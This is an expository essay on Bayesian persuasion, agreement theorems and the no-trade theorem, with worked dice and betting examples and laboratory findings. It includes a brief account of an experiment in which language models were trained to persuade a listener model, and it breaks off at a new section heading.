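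Hearing the same figure again can change a rational person's mind, because agent 2 does not know at first that agent 1 is an expert. Agent 1 would open with "three quarters" in every row of the table, but in some of the other rows, agent 1 would give a different answer after hearing agent 2 say "one quarter". When agent 1 repeats "three quarters", agent 2 can rule those rows out. Agent 2's second "one quarter" gives agent 1 another chance to change its answer, and when agent 1 says "three quarters" a third time, agent 2 can rule out the last alternative.

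Repetition can therefore persuade an exact Bayesian, but only if the speaker would have said something else in other circumstances. If agent 2 knew that agent 1 would repeat "three quarters" whatever agent 2 replied, hearing it a second time would have no effect. The same reasoning applies to silence, which Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis treat as repeating one's last opinion. Someone who keeps revising their opinion while an expert stays silent may be learning that the expert has not changed theirs.

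### What a transcript can show

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's main theorem in 2023 extends this to every finite conversation. If two people state probabilities in turn and one says 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately, because being certain amounts to claiming a proof. Any finite list of probabilities that meets this condition is possible. For some common prior and some pair of information partitions, two exact Bayesians would state exactly those probabilities and then agree on the last one. One of them can be 99.9999% sure of something and then 99.9999% sure of the opposite. Polemarchakis had reached a similar result in 2016, and Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet extended it to infinite conversations in 2022.

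A transcript of someone being persuaded is not enough to show that they were irrational. Suppose a listener starts out 20% confident in a claim, keeps hearing the other person say "90%", and moves to 85%, back to 30% and finally to 90%. Each figure could be the correct response to what the listener had learned by then, even though the sequence looks like giving in to pressure.

An observer who has more than the transcript may be able to tell whether the speakers were exact Bayesians. The theorem relies on constructing private information for both speakers. If the observer knows that the two had identical partitions and a common prior, then neither had private information, and exact Bayesians would have stated the same figure throughout. Any change in either speaker's figure would then show that at least one of them was not updating exactly, either during the conversation or before it.

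A large collection of transcripts would also help, because the martingale property limits how opinions change on average. Suppose many listeners start at 20%, and their prior correctly reflects how often such events happen and what speakers tend to say about them. Some will rise and others fall, but their final figures should average 20%. If they average 50%, speakers are moving them in a predictable direction, which could not happen to exact Bayesians with that prior.

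A long conversation between exact Bayesians requires an unusual prior, since by the 1982 result almost any prior would bring the two people to their final opinion in one step. The priors in the theorem would therefore seem contrived if people stated their probabilities to many decimal places. But someone who says "about 70%" would say the same in many different states, so the listener cannot tell which of them is true and may have much more to learn from the next reply.

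### Belief exchange in the laboratory

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and private information*, compared a process of this kind with how people behave in an experiment. Each participant acted on some private information. The experimenters then published a statistic summarising everyone's actions, and participants could revise their own before the next statistic appeared. In the theoretical model, perfect Bayesians continue until they have pooled all their information. The participants behaved roughly as the model predicted, but they were clearly less efficient and pooled only part of what they knew.

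This inference is harder than the one in the two-person procedure, because a summary statistic does not show what each person did. Some of the shortfall may therefore be due to the difficulty of the reasoning rather than reluctance to learn from others.

In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs* (Oprea and Yuksel, 2021), participants took an IQ test and estimated how well they had done compared with others, a question in which they had a personal stake. They updated their estimates in real time. Partway through, each participant and someone who had performed similarly began to see each other's estimates. Because their results were similar, each one's estimate was evidence about the other's performance, whether or not it was welcome.

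The participants' estimates were already biased before the exchange, and seeing each other's estimates made the bias much worse because they responded very unevenly to the other person's beliefs. Oprea and Yuksel found no such pattern when participants received objective public signals instead, so a general difficulty with updating cannot explain the result. A Bayesian dialogue depends on people treating another person's opinion as evidence like any other, which the participants did not do.

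## Why do rational traders with private information refuse to bet?

An offer to trade can reveal what someone knows, just as a stated probability can. Milgrom and Stokey begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop during the growing season. If the report is bad, the trader expects grain to become scarce and would like to buy futures, which are contracts that set a price now for grain delivered later. But any seller will wonder why the trader wants them. Milgrom and Stokey proved that, under certain conditions, the two will not trade.

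### What the theorem requires

The model separates facts that affect payoffs, such as the size of the harvest, from signals that matter only as evidence about those facts, such as a harvest report. The theorem has four conditions.

1. Before anyone receives private information, the traders have already made every deal about the payoff-relevant facts that would help some of them without hurting others. Economists call such a starting position *Pareto optimal*.
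2. The traders are risk-averse, or at least do not enjoy risk for its own sake.
3. The traders have *concordant beliefs*, meaning that they agree on how likely each signal is given the payoff-relevant facts.
4. When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible (nobody receives anything that someone else does not give up) and that everyone finds it at least as good as not trading.

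Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If they are all strictly risk-averse, they do not trade.

The first condition removes the ordinary reasons for trade. A farmer who wanted insurance against a bad harvest has already bought it, so the only remaining reason to trade is the hope of winning a bet.

The proof uses the same set P as Aumann's theorem, the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that everyone accepts a trade, and at least one trader strictly prefers it to no trade. Everyone must then accept it at every state in P. Before receiving any private information, the traders could have signed a contract to make this trade if the state was in P and to do nothing otherwise. P consists of whole cells of each trader's partition, and in each of those cells the trader considers the trade at least as good as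 no trade. Averaging over the cells, everyone would have considered the contract at least as good as no contract, and one trader would have strictly preferred it. The starting position was therefore not Pareto optimal, which contradicts the first condition.

This contract may depend on the signals, but the first condition covers only contracts that depend on the payoff-relevant facts alone. Milgrom and Stokey therefore replace each payment with its average given those facts. Traders with concordant beliefs calculate the same averages, so the payments still balance. Traders who do not enjoy risk lose nothing when the payments vary less.

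That leaves trades that everyone is indifferent about. Strictly risk-averse traders would rather make half of such a trade than all or none of it, so the half-trade would also have improved on the starting position.

### A bet that unravels

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the role of common knowledge with a one-dollar bet on a fact, θ, which is either 1 or 2. Agent 1 wins a dollar from agent 2 if θ is 1 and pays agent 2 a dollar if θ is 2. Each agent learns something different about a signal, x, which ranges from 1 to 5. The agents share the prior in the second and third columns and care only about their average winnings.

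| x | Prior probability with θ = 1 | Prior probability with θ = 2 | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's chance of winning | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {1} | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | {5} | 1/5 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |

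Suppose x is 3. Naive agents look only at their own chances. Each calculates a 2/3 chance of winning and expects to gain 33 cents, so both accept. They cannot both be right, because whatever one wins the other loses. Someone who knew that x was 3 would give each an even chance.

A slightly more sophisticated agent 1 asks whether agent 2's acceptance is a bad sign. Agent 1 knows that x is 3 or 4. Agent 2 would have a 2/3 chance of winning if x is 3 and a 5/9 chance if x is 4, so agent 2 would accept either way. Agent 1 concludes that the acceptance reveals nothing, and bets. Agent 2 reasons the same way and also bets.

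Agents with *rational expectations* also take into account that the other agent is reasoning about them. The bet then unravels from both ends of the table:

- At x = 1, agent 2 knows the signal exactly, has only a 1/5 chance of winning and refuses. An agent 1 who has learned {1, 2} will therefore get a bet only if x is 2, where agent 1's chance is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 1/4. So agent 1 refuses too.
- At x = 5, agent 1 refuses for the same reason. An agent 2 who has learned {4, 5} will get a bet only if x is 4, where agent 2's chance is also 1/4, and refuses.
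- An agent 1 who has learned {3, 4} now knows that agent 2 would refuse at 4. An agent 2 who has learned {2, 3} knows that agent 1 would refuse at 2. For both, the bet can take place only if x is 3, where the odds are even.

So both agents are willing to bet only at x = 3, where neither expects to gain. If they are even slightly risk-averse, they refuse there as well.

At x = 3, each naive agent knew that the other was willing to bet, but this was not common knowledge. Agent 1 could not rule out x = 4. If x had been 4, agent 2 could not have ruled out x = 5, where agent 1 would have refused to bet.

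### The offer as a message

If agent 1 has learned that x is in {1, 2}, it starts with a 5/9 chance of winning. That chance falls to 1/4 if agent 2 agrees to bet, because agent 2 would have refused at x = 1. Agent 2's acceptance is therefore persuasive, even though agent 2 has said nothing about the signal. Because the bet only matters if agent 2 accepts, a rational agent 1 can work out what acceptance would mean and refuse without waiting for an answer.

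The economist Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. Each trader's willingness to bet persuades the other to refuse, so the absence of a bet doesn't mean that they can't influence each other.

Willingness to bet is persuasive here only because it reveals private information. If both agents had seen x, agent 1 would already know the information behind agent 2's decision, so hearing agent 2 accept would not change agent 1's probability. They would also agree on the odds from the start and have no reason to bet.

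### Traders who start with different opinions

The two agents in the example have a common prior, but the theorem does not require one. Concordant beliefs allow traders to disagree about the payoff-relevant facts, as long as they agree on what the signals mean.

Suppose Ann thinks the probability of a drought is 50% and Ben thinks it is 30%. Ann can immediately buy contracts from Ben that pay out if there is a drought, until neither wants to trade more at the current price. A forecast then comes out that both consider twice as likely if a drought is coming as if one is not. It doubles both traders' odds, Ann's from 1:1 to 2:1 and Ben's from 3:7 to 6:7, so they still disagree, at about 67% and 46%. If the price of a contract that pays in a drought also doubles, relative to one that pays if there is no drought, neither has any reason to trade again.

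The price change also shows how strong the evidence was. An onlooker who sees the relative price double can infer that the forecast was twice as likely before a drought as otherwise, without knowing what Ann and Ben own or what they believed at the start. Milgrom and Stokey proved that when signals are private, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in relative prices reveals everything the traders collectively know about the payoff-relevant facts. Prices may reveal less in other equilibria, but if traders are strictly risk-averse, the price change still "swamps" each private signal, meaning that once traders have seen it, their own signal tells them nothing more about those facts.

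If Ben thought the forecaster was no better than chance, his odds would stay at 3:7 while Ann's doubled, and they would want to trade again. Milgrom and Stokey found that traders with smooth, risk-averse preferences will not trade again after public news if and only if they agree on how much more likely the news is under one set of facts than under another. Conversely, in finite models, if there is no bet that both sides would knowingly welcome, their beliefs could have come from a common prior.

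### Betting in the laboratory

People do bet in experiments where the theory predicts they won't. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, used games much like the one in the table. Each game had three equally likely states, A, B and C. One player learned whether the state was C, and the other learned whether it was A. Each could bet or take a sure payment, and the bet took place only if both accepted. In some games the right choice was to bet, so participants could go wrong by betting too little as well as too much.

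Participants made the right choice at least 95% of the time when they knew the exact state, about half the time when they had to work out what a fully informed opponent would do, and about a quarter of the time when they had to predict how an opponent would reason about them.

Brocas and colleagues also hid the payoffs behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones people opened. In the hardest cases, players had to check their own payoff in a state they knew had not occurred, because their opponent could not rule it out. Similarly, in Milgrom and Stokey's example, an agent 1 who has learned {3, 4} must consider what would happen at 5. Many participants never opened the box for the state they had ruled out. Even those who opened every box they needed chose correctly only about a third of the time in these cases.

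The few participants who usually looked at the right boxes and made the equilibrium choice did not earn the most. They acted as if their opponents were more rational than they were, so they missed chances to profit from their opponents' mistakes. Refusing a bet because the other side must know something is the right response only if the other side's decision depends on what they know.

Other experiments let people set their own prices. In Carrillo and Palfrey's *No trade* (2011), a buyer and a seller each had private information about an asset that was worth the same to both, and their combined information determined its value exactly. They should never have traded, but they did 19% to 35% of the time, depending on the version.

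Carrillo and Palfrey's *No Trade* (2007), an earlier report on the research, shows that sellers lost by trading in one version of the experiment. The 86 participants played 20 rounds, with signals from 0 to 100. In this version, the asset was worth the average of the two signals and the seller named a price. If buyers had accepted every offer, sellers would have gained an average of 13.9 points per round. But buyers tended to accept when their own signals were high, so sellers lost an average of 4.6 points on each sale they made. Participants took both roles and saw the other person's signal after every round, yet Carrillo and Palfrey found no clear evidence that they learned.

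Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2011), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, found that participants did learn. The value of their asset was the sum of two clues and random noise. Each participant saw one clue and named a buying price and a selling price. When the clues explained most of the asset's value, pairs traded 26% of the time in the first ten rounds, 19% in the next ten and 11% in the last ten. Trade stayed at around 30% in a comparison market that paid both sides a small commission, which made some trade rational. Much of the decline came from people setting more cautious prices after losing money. A 20-round experiment like Carrillo and Palfrey's would have ended before most of the decline.

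Zero trade may also be the wrong benchmark. Angrisani and colleagues suspected that some participants would trade because they were bored or thought the experimenters expected it, so they ran a version in which everyone saw both clues. These equally informed pairs still traded about 12% of the time in the last ten rounds, compared with about 17% in the corresponding market with private clues. Most of the remaining trade in the private-clue market may therefore have had little to do with private information.

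In *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, Magnani and Oprea (2026) tried to separate the causes. Each of their 250 participants owned a red or a blue item and received an imperfect clue about which colour was worth $10 and which was worth $2. Paired participants with different items could swap if both agreed, at a cost of $2 each. Someone whose clue suggests that they own the $2 item might want to swap. But if the other person also swaps only after an unfavourable clue, the two clues cancel out and each item is equally likely to be the valuable one, so both people pay $2 for a swap with no expected gain.

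When participants saw only their own clue and it was unfavourable, 66% agreed to swap. This fell to 32% when they also saw the other person's clue and it pointed the other way. Seeing both clues gave them exactly the information they should otherwise have inferred from the other person's willingness to swap, so about half of the trade disappeared once they no longer had to make that inference. When their own clue was favourable, 10–20% agreed to swap, which Magnani and Oprea treat as a measure of random error. They attribute the rest of the trade mainly to people giving their own clue too much weight.

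The results barely changed when Magnani and Oprea excluded participants with a low opinion of other people's ability, so participants were not simply dismissing their partners as foolish. Overconfidence did not explain the trade either. When the accuracy of the clues depended on an intelligence test, people swapped more often, but those who overrated themselves relative to others were no more likely to swap. People may also misjudge how much the other side knows, as Spurlino (2026) argues from another two-player trading game in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*.

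### Why real markets trade

Investors trade far more than their need for cash or insurance seems to explain. Magnani and Oprea cite the economist Kenneth French's observation that equity investors turned over their combined holdings more than twice in 2007. If a trade is purely speculative, at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail.

Economists most often assume that some people are *noise traders*, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. With noise traders in the market, an offer is weaker evidence of what the other trader knows, as a small change to Milgrom and Stokey's example shows. Suppose each agent has a one in ten chance of betting for fun, whatever the signal. If agent 1 has learned {3, 4}, he can now hope that x is 4 and that agent 2 is betting for fun. If agent 2 otherwise bets only on {2, 3}, agent 1's chance of winning is (0.05 + 0.015) ÷ (0.10 + 0.02),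 or about 54%. Agent 2's chance on {2, 3} is the same, by the same reasoning. Serious bettors now accept at x = 3 even if they are slightly risk-averse, and their expected profit comes from those who bet for fun.

*Information-based trade* (Bond and Eraslan, 2006) lists several other explanations for why trade occurs. Traders may disagree about what news means (their beliefs are not concordant). Some may be unable to trade certain assets, which leaves useful deals unmade before the news arrives. With several rounds of trading, the allocation of assets between rounds may also be inefficient.

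Bond and Eraslan add a case in which trade makes the asset more valuable. Suppose a firm's owner must choose between restructuring and liquidating it. Restructuring makes the firm worth 2 in a strong market, liquidating makes it worth 1 in a weak market, and the wrong choice makes it worthless. Both markets are equally likely, and the owner and a potential buyer each have a separate signal that is right three times out of four.

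The buyer offers 0.8. An owner with a "weak" signal sells, because they would otherwise liquidate and expect 0.75. An owner with a "strong" signal expects 1.5 and keeps the firm. The buyer therefore learns from a sale that the owner's signal was "weak". If the buyer's own signal is "strong", the two signals cancel out, and restructuring is worth 1 on average. If it is also "weak", the market is weak with probability 9/10, and liquidating is worth 0.9. The buyer gains either way. The owner's willingness to sell is bad news about the market, but it helps the buyer decide what to do with the firm. Milgrom and Stokey's model excludes this because an asset's payoff in the model cannot depend on what its owner has learned.

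Some investors probably make mistakes, some by processing information badly. Angrisani and colleagues cite Terrance Odean's 1999 study of customers at a discount broker. Odean excluded trades that a need for cash, rebalancing or tax might explain, and found that the rest lost money even before costs.

### Does the theorem assume away how prices form?

Milgrom and Stokey recognised that their result makes it hard to explain why traders would gather information they cannot profit from, and how that information would get into prices. They replied that only a model of how prices form could explain this, but that their theorem would apply to every such model with rational expectations.

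The economist David Glasner finds this inadequate in *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, a 2021 post on the blog Uneasy Money. He argues that rational expectations remove the need for a theory of price formation because they assume that everyone can already calculate the equilibrium price. In his view, the conclusion that private information is never profitable is so clearly false that it should count against that assumption. He also doubts that traders can infer information from price changes, since a price can change for more than one reason.

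The point about price changes does limit Milgrom and Stokey's results about what people can learn from prices. An onlooker could learn from the doubled price of Ann and Ben's drought contracts only because nothing but the forecast had changed. But the no-trade theorem does not require anyone to observe a price, and Carrillo and Palfrey proved a version in which the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses.

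Suppose that the buyer and seller trade at some price, and that the asset's value depends only on their two signals and rises with each. Let v be the asset's value when the seller has the highest signal at which they would offer that price and the buyer has the lowest signal at which they would accept it. A seller with that highest signal knows that the asset is worth at least v if the buyer accepts, and so sells only if the price is above v. A buyer with that lowest signal knows that the asset is worth at most v if the seller is offering this price, and so buys only if the price is below v. The price cannot be both above and below v, so the trade cannot happen.

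The traders in this argument don't have to calculate an equilibrium price, and their attitudes to risk make no difference. But each trader has to know which signals would lead the other to trade, and the proof does not explain how they learn this. In Angrisani and colleagues' experiment, participants learned from losing money over 30 rounds to behave more as if they knew this, but they learned more slowly when the asset's value was noisier.

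## Can a message move a listener who already has the speaker's information?

In Milgrom and Stokey's bet, each agent could learn from the other's acceptance only because the other had private information. Likewise, if a listener already has all the speaker's information and updates exactly, no message from the speaker will change the listener's probability for the facts they are discussing.

### Why the message cancels out

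Suppose the speaker and the listener have both read the two slips about the die, "even" and "high", so the listener assigns a six probability 1/2. The speaker wants the listener to believe the roll is a six and says, "I'm sure it's a six."

To update on this, the listener compares how likely the speaker was to say it after a 4 and after a 6. The speaker can't tell those two cases apart, so the two figures must be the same. If both are 90%, the listener's new probability is

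(1/6 × 0.9) ÷ (1/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.9) = 1/2.

The 0.9 cancels, as any other positive number would.

The general argument is just as short. Let K be the listener's cell. The listener has all the speaker's information, so the speaker knows the same things in every state in K. What the speaker says may also depend on noise, such as a mood or a coin toss, but only on noise that has no bearing on which state in K is the true one. The message m therefore has the same probability, c, in every state in K. For any event E that concerns those states,

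p(E given K and m) = (c × p(E and K)) ÷ (c × p(K)) = p(E given K).

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal *neutral* if it leaves every possible prior unchanged, and notes that this happens exactly when the signal is equally likely whatever the truth is. Once the listener has taken their own evidence into account, a message from someone who knows nothing more is neutral.

### What the result needs

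The calculation works for any prior. A listener who thinks the die is loaded, like agent 2 in the earlier example, stays at 2/3, and one who thinks it is fair stays at 1/2. The speaker's prior doesn't enter the formula. So two people who disagree because they started from different probabilities will still disagree after they talk.

The speaker's honesty makes no difference either. A liar and an honest person would say "I'm sure it's a six" with different probabilities, but each would be as likely to say it after a 4 as after a 6. A listener who doesn't know which kind of person is speaking can average the two probabilities, and the result is still the same for both rolls, as long as the speaker's honesty is not itself a clue to the roll.

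Aumann's theorem requires common knowledge, but here the listener only has to know that the speaker has nothing to add. The speaker does not have to know what the listener knows, nor does the listener have to know what the speaker thinks about that. But if the listener thinks there is a one in ten chance that the speaker has peeked at the die and would report it truthfully, the listener would expect to hear "six" with probability 0.91 after a 6 and 0.81 after a 4. Hearing "six" would then move the listener from 50% to about 53%, even if the speaker hadn't peeked.

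A long conversation counts as one long message, so repetition has no effect. Selective emphasis has no effect either. If a speaker mentions only the shared facts that favour one side, the message still depends only on shared facts, and the listener has already taken the omitted ones into account.

The result depends heavily on exact updating. The formula assumes that the listener's probability for E was already p(E given K) before the speaker began, which is not true of someone who has read both slips but used only one. A speaker may also propose an interpretation of the evidence that the listener has never considered, which adds to the list of states.

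### Choosing what to find out

A speaker who starts with no more information than the listener can still have influence by deciding what both of them will learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed this in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both think that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants a just verdict and considers the two possible errors equally bad, so she convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts.)

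The prosecutor chooses an investigation, meaning which tests to run and which witnesses to question. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. With no investigation, she always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent defendants. The results for 100 defendants are as follows:

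| | Report says "guilty" | Report says "innocent" | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Judge's probability of guilt | 30/60 = 0.5 | 0/40 = 0 | 30/100 = 0.3 |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit | |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her average belief that a defendant is guilty is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on the prosecutor, so he can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages 0.3.

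The restriction also limits the prosecutor to a 60% conviction rate. At least half of the defendants the judge convicts must be guilty, and only 30 of the 100 are, so the judge can convict at most 60.

The prosecutor has raised the average verdict, which is possible because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction when the probability she assigns to guilt reaches 0.5. An "innocent" report doesn't hurt him, since she was going to acquit anyway, and a "guilty" report raises that probability just enough for her to convict. If he instead earned a bonus proportional to the probability she assigns to guilt, no investigation would raise his expected pay.

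The judge does not lose by listening either. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, again 70 in total. The investigation gives her real information, but the prosecutor has designed it so that it does not increase the number of verdicts she gets right.

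This is consistent with the earlier result, because the report contains something the judge did not know. Once she has read it, a closing speech about it will not change her beliefs if she is an exact Bayesian.

The prosecutor's influence also depends on not being able to falsify the report. If he could write "guilty" whatever he found, he always would, and the judge would ignore the report and acquit everyone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) covers the cases in between, where a report sometimes gives the real findings and sometimes says whatever an interested party wants, and the reader can't tell which. Suppose the prosecutor can write "guilty" on a random 10% of reports. With the investigation above, 34 innocent and 30 guilty defendants in every 100 would then have "guilty" reports, so the judge would put the probability of guilt at 47% and acquit. To get convictions, the prosecutor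 must choose a more accurate investigation. If he can tamper with more than 3/7 of the reports, the judge never convicts, even if the investigation is perfect.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that real institutions often supply the necessary commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors will willingly disclose evidence against the accused. Major journals consider a medical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica (2019), in the review *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds the example of schools, which can improve their students' job prospects by publishing a policy of giving only coarse grades. If a speaker has no such commitment, the theory still gives an upper limit on the speaker's gain, because no other form of communication in these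 models gives a larger one.

### Showing the evidence

Many speakers have evidence they did not choose in advance, and decide how much of it to show. If they can prove what they say, a sceptical listener can often make them reveal everything.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) uses a box of apples to explain why sellers disclose what they know. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie but can be vague. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Sellers therefore do best to state the exact number. Economists call this *unravelling*,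 because in any group of sellers using the same vague label, the one with the most apples does better by stating the number, then the one with the next most, and so on.

Milgrom proved a general version for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. The salesman could always show the buyer everything, so whatever he reports must lead to an estimate of quality at least as high as the one the buyer would reach with all the facts. But a rational buyer who hears a report averages those full-information estimates over all the cases in which the salesman would have made that report. An average can be at least as high as every number in it only if the numbers are all equal. So in each case the buyer reaches the same estimate as she would with all the facts.

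The seller's label changes the buyer's beliefs, often greatly, but the seller cannot control the direction. The missing label also changes them, but neither would affect a buyer who had already counted the apples.

When nobody can check a seller's statements, the seller can offer a warranty instead. In Grossman's example, a car's construction is hard to describe or verify, but anyone can tell whether the car has broken down. Risk-averse buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover against breakdowns.

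### Why people keep quiet anyway

Unravelling only works if the buyer can tell that the seller is withholding information. Suppose instead that every number of apples is equally likely, but there is a 50% chance that the seller never counted them and a seller who hasn't counted can't prove it. A buyer who sees no label then can't tell whether the seller is hiding a low count or doesn't have one. Sellers who know they have about 41 apples or fewer will say nothing, and buyers who see no label will expect about 41.

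In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) list this kind of uncertainty among the known obstacles to unravelling, along with disclosure costs and naive listeners. They add another, which arises when the speaker would gain nothing by revealing everything. Suppose a coat costs a shop nothing to supply, and the shop knows only that the coat's value to a customer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The shop's best price is $50. If the customer proves that the coat is worth exactly $40 to her, the shop will charge her $40, so she gains nothing from full disclosure.

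But she can gain by proving less. If customers who value the coat at under $50 prove only that, the shop's best price for them is $25, and she pays $15 less than the coat is worth to her. The other customers still pay $50. No customer does better by proving something else if the shop responds to any other message by assuming the highest value consistent with it. Ali and colleagues show that, in a broad class of such settings, people who only choose what to disclose can come as close as they like to any outcome that could be achieved by a designer who commits in advance to a rule for revealing information.

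A speaker may also not know which facts the audience will like. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses this case and cites a 2015 finding by Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith that the simple apple story can't explain. Top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. If silence were a sign of bad news, the top schools would have the most to lose by not disclosing.

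Listeners are also less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory disclosure game in which senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood this, because their beliefs about receivers' actions were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld.

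Milgrom considered another limit, a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts. The salesman can then report the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer will assume that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer knows less than the salesman could have shown, but is not misled on average.

### Predicting which way someone will move

A speaker can also have new private evidence that nobody can verify, as in the Bayesian dialogues. Such a speaker can often foresee the listener's reaction. For example, a trusted witness who saw the defendant running away can expect the judge's probability of guilt to rise. But Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that if the two share a common prior, the speaker cannot tell the listener whether the listener's estimate will, on average, end up above or below the speaker's own.

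Suppose agent 1 has learned that a fair die shows an even number, and so gives a six a probability of 1/3. Agent 2 is about to learn whether the roll is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Without hearing from agent 1, agent 2 will give a six a probability of 0 after a low roll and 1/3 after a high one. An even roll has a 1/3 chance of being low and a 2/3 chance of being high, so agent 1 expects agent 2's estimate to average 2/9. Agent 1 can therefore privately predict that agent 2's estimate will be too low on average.

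Now suppose agent 1 announces this prediction. Agent 2 infers that the roll is even, because after an odd roll agent 1's own estimate would have been 0 and agent 1 would have predicted that agent 2's would be too high. Agent 2's estimate will still go to 0 after a low roll, but will now go to 1/2 after a high one. Agent 1's forecast of agent 2's estimate becomes 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. This equals agent 1's own estimate, so the announcement has made the prediction false.

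The two are certain to disagree after agent 2 learns more, since agent 2 will be at 0 or 1/2 and agent 1 at 1/3. Agent 2 is twice as likely to move up as down, but the move down is twice as large, so the expected difference is zero.

Hanson's proof extends the averaging argument behind Aumann's theorem. Agent 1's estimate, agent 2's estimate, and agent 1's forecast of agent 2's estimate all have the same average over P. The gap between agent 1's forecast and its own estimate therefore averages zero. If both agents know, and know that they know, that this gap is never negative, it must be zero everywhere in P.

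Unlike Aumann's theorem, this result applies in the middle of a conversation, even while new private evidence is arriving. Hanson thinks this should make it easier to test, though "far from easy". The result seems to rule out much ordinary talk. People often tell a colleague "you're going to think this estimate is too high" and then leave the estimate unchanged.

If a speaker and a listener are rational and have the same prior and the same information, the speaker can't predict, even privately, which way the listener's estimate will move. The speaker's best forecast of the listener's estimate next week is the listener's estimate today, whatever evidence arrives before then. If the speaker can predict the direction, at least one of these assumptions is false.

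The cause is easier to identify if we know what the listener is responding to. If new evidence is coming, the cause may be different priors. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when priors differ, each side expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to its own prior. If the listener is responding only to the speaker's words, different priors can't explain it, because the words should have had no effect under any prior. The listener must have lacked some of the speaker's information, suspected that the speaker knew more, or failed to update exactly.

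An experiment with language models shows how this test might work. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to move a listener model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, towards a chosen position on claims from debate datasets. Stronger senders such as DeepSeek-R1 produced larger shifts, and reinforcement learning that rewarded successful persuasion made even a small sender much more effective. Forty-five human annotators reviewed 149 of the conversations, and their ratings suggested that the listener's shifts were mostly reasonable in direction and size.

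But a listener's opinions can look reasonable in each conversation and still shift predictably across many. An exact Bayesian's choices can shift predictably if its verdict jumps at a threshold, as the judge's does. The listening model chose among seven stances, which probably track belief more closely than a verdict does. Its large average shifts towards whatever position the sender was given therefore suggest that it was not an exact Bayesian. Cheng and You also kept the listening model fixed while they trained the senders, so it could not learn to discount the messages they learned to send.

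### Influence without new beliefs about the facts

People also use messages to change what others do without changing their view of the facts. Kamenica distinguishes three ways of influencing behaviour: changing people's incentives, making an action easier for them, and giving them information. Only the last is persuasion in the sense used here.

Threats and promises change incentives. In the prosecutor example, the judge values a just verdict at 1 and an unjust one at 0. With a 0.3 probability of guilt, she expects 0.7 from acquitting and 0.3 from convicting. If the speaker promises her a reward worth more than 0.4 for a conviction, or threatens an equally large penalty for an acquittal, she will convict without changing her mind about the defendant. She has to believe the promise or threat, so the message changes her belief about what the speaker will do, which the speaker knew and she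 did not.

A message can also coordinate people. If two friends have agreed to meet but haven't chosen between two cafés that suit them equally well, one can settle it by writing "the one by the station". Neither learns anything about the cafés, but each now expects the other to be there.

Some messages make an action easier. Kamenica's example is teaching drivers to open the car door with their right hand, which makes them turn and see whether a cyclist is coming.

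Finally, a message can change what someone wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude this from their model by holding the judge's preferences fixed, but real lawyers can try to change them. Suppose the prosecutor describes what the victim went through, and the judge comes to feel that acquitting a guilty person is three times as bad as convicting an innocent one. She will now convict whenever she puts the probability of guilt above 1/4, so she convicts at 0.3, the same estimate she had before.

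## What changes when priors differ?

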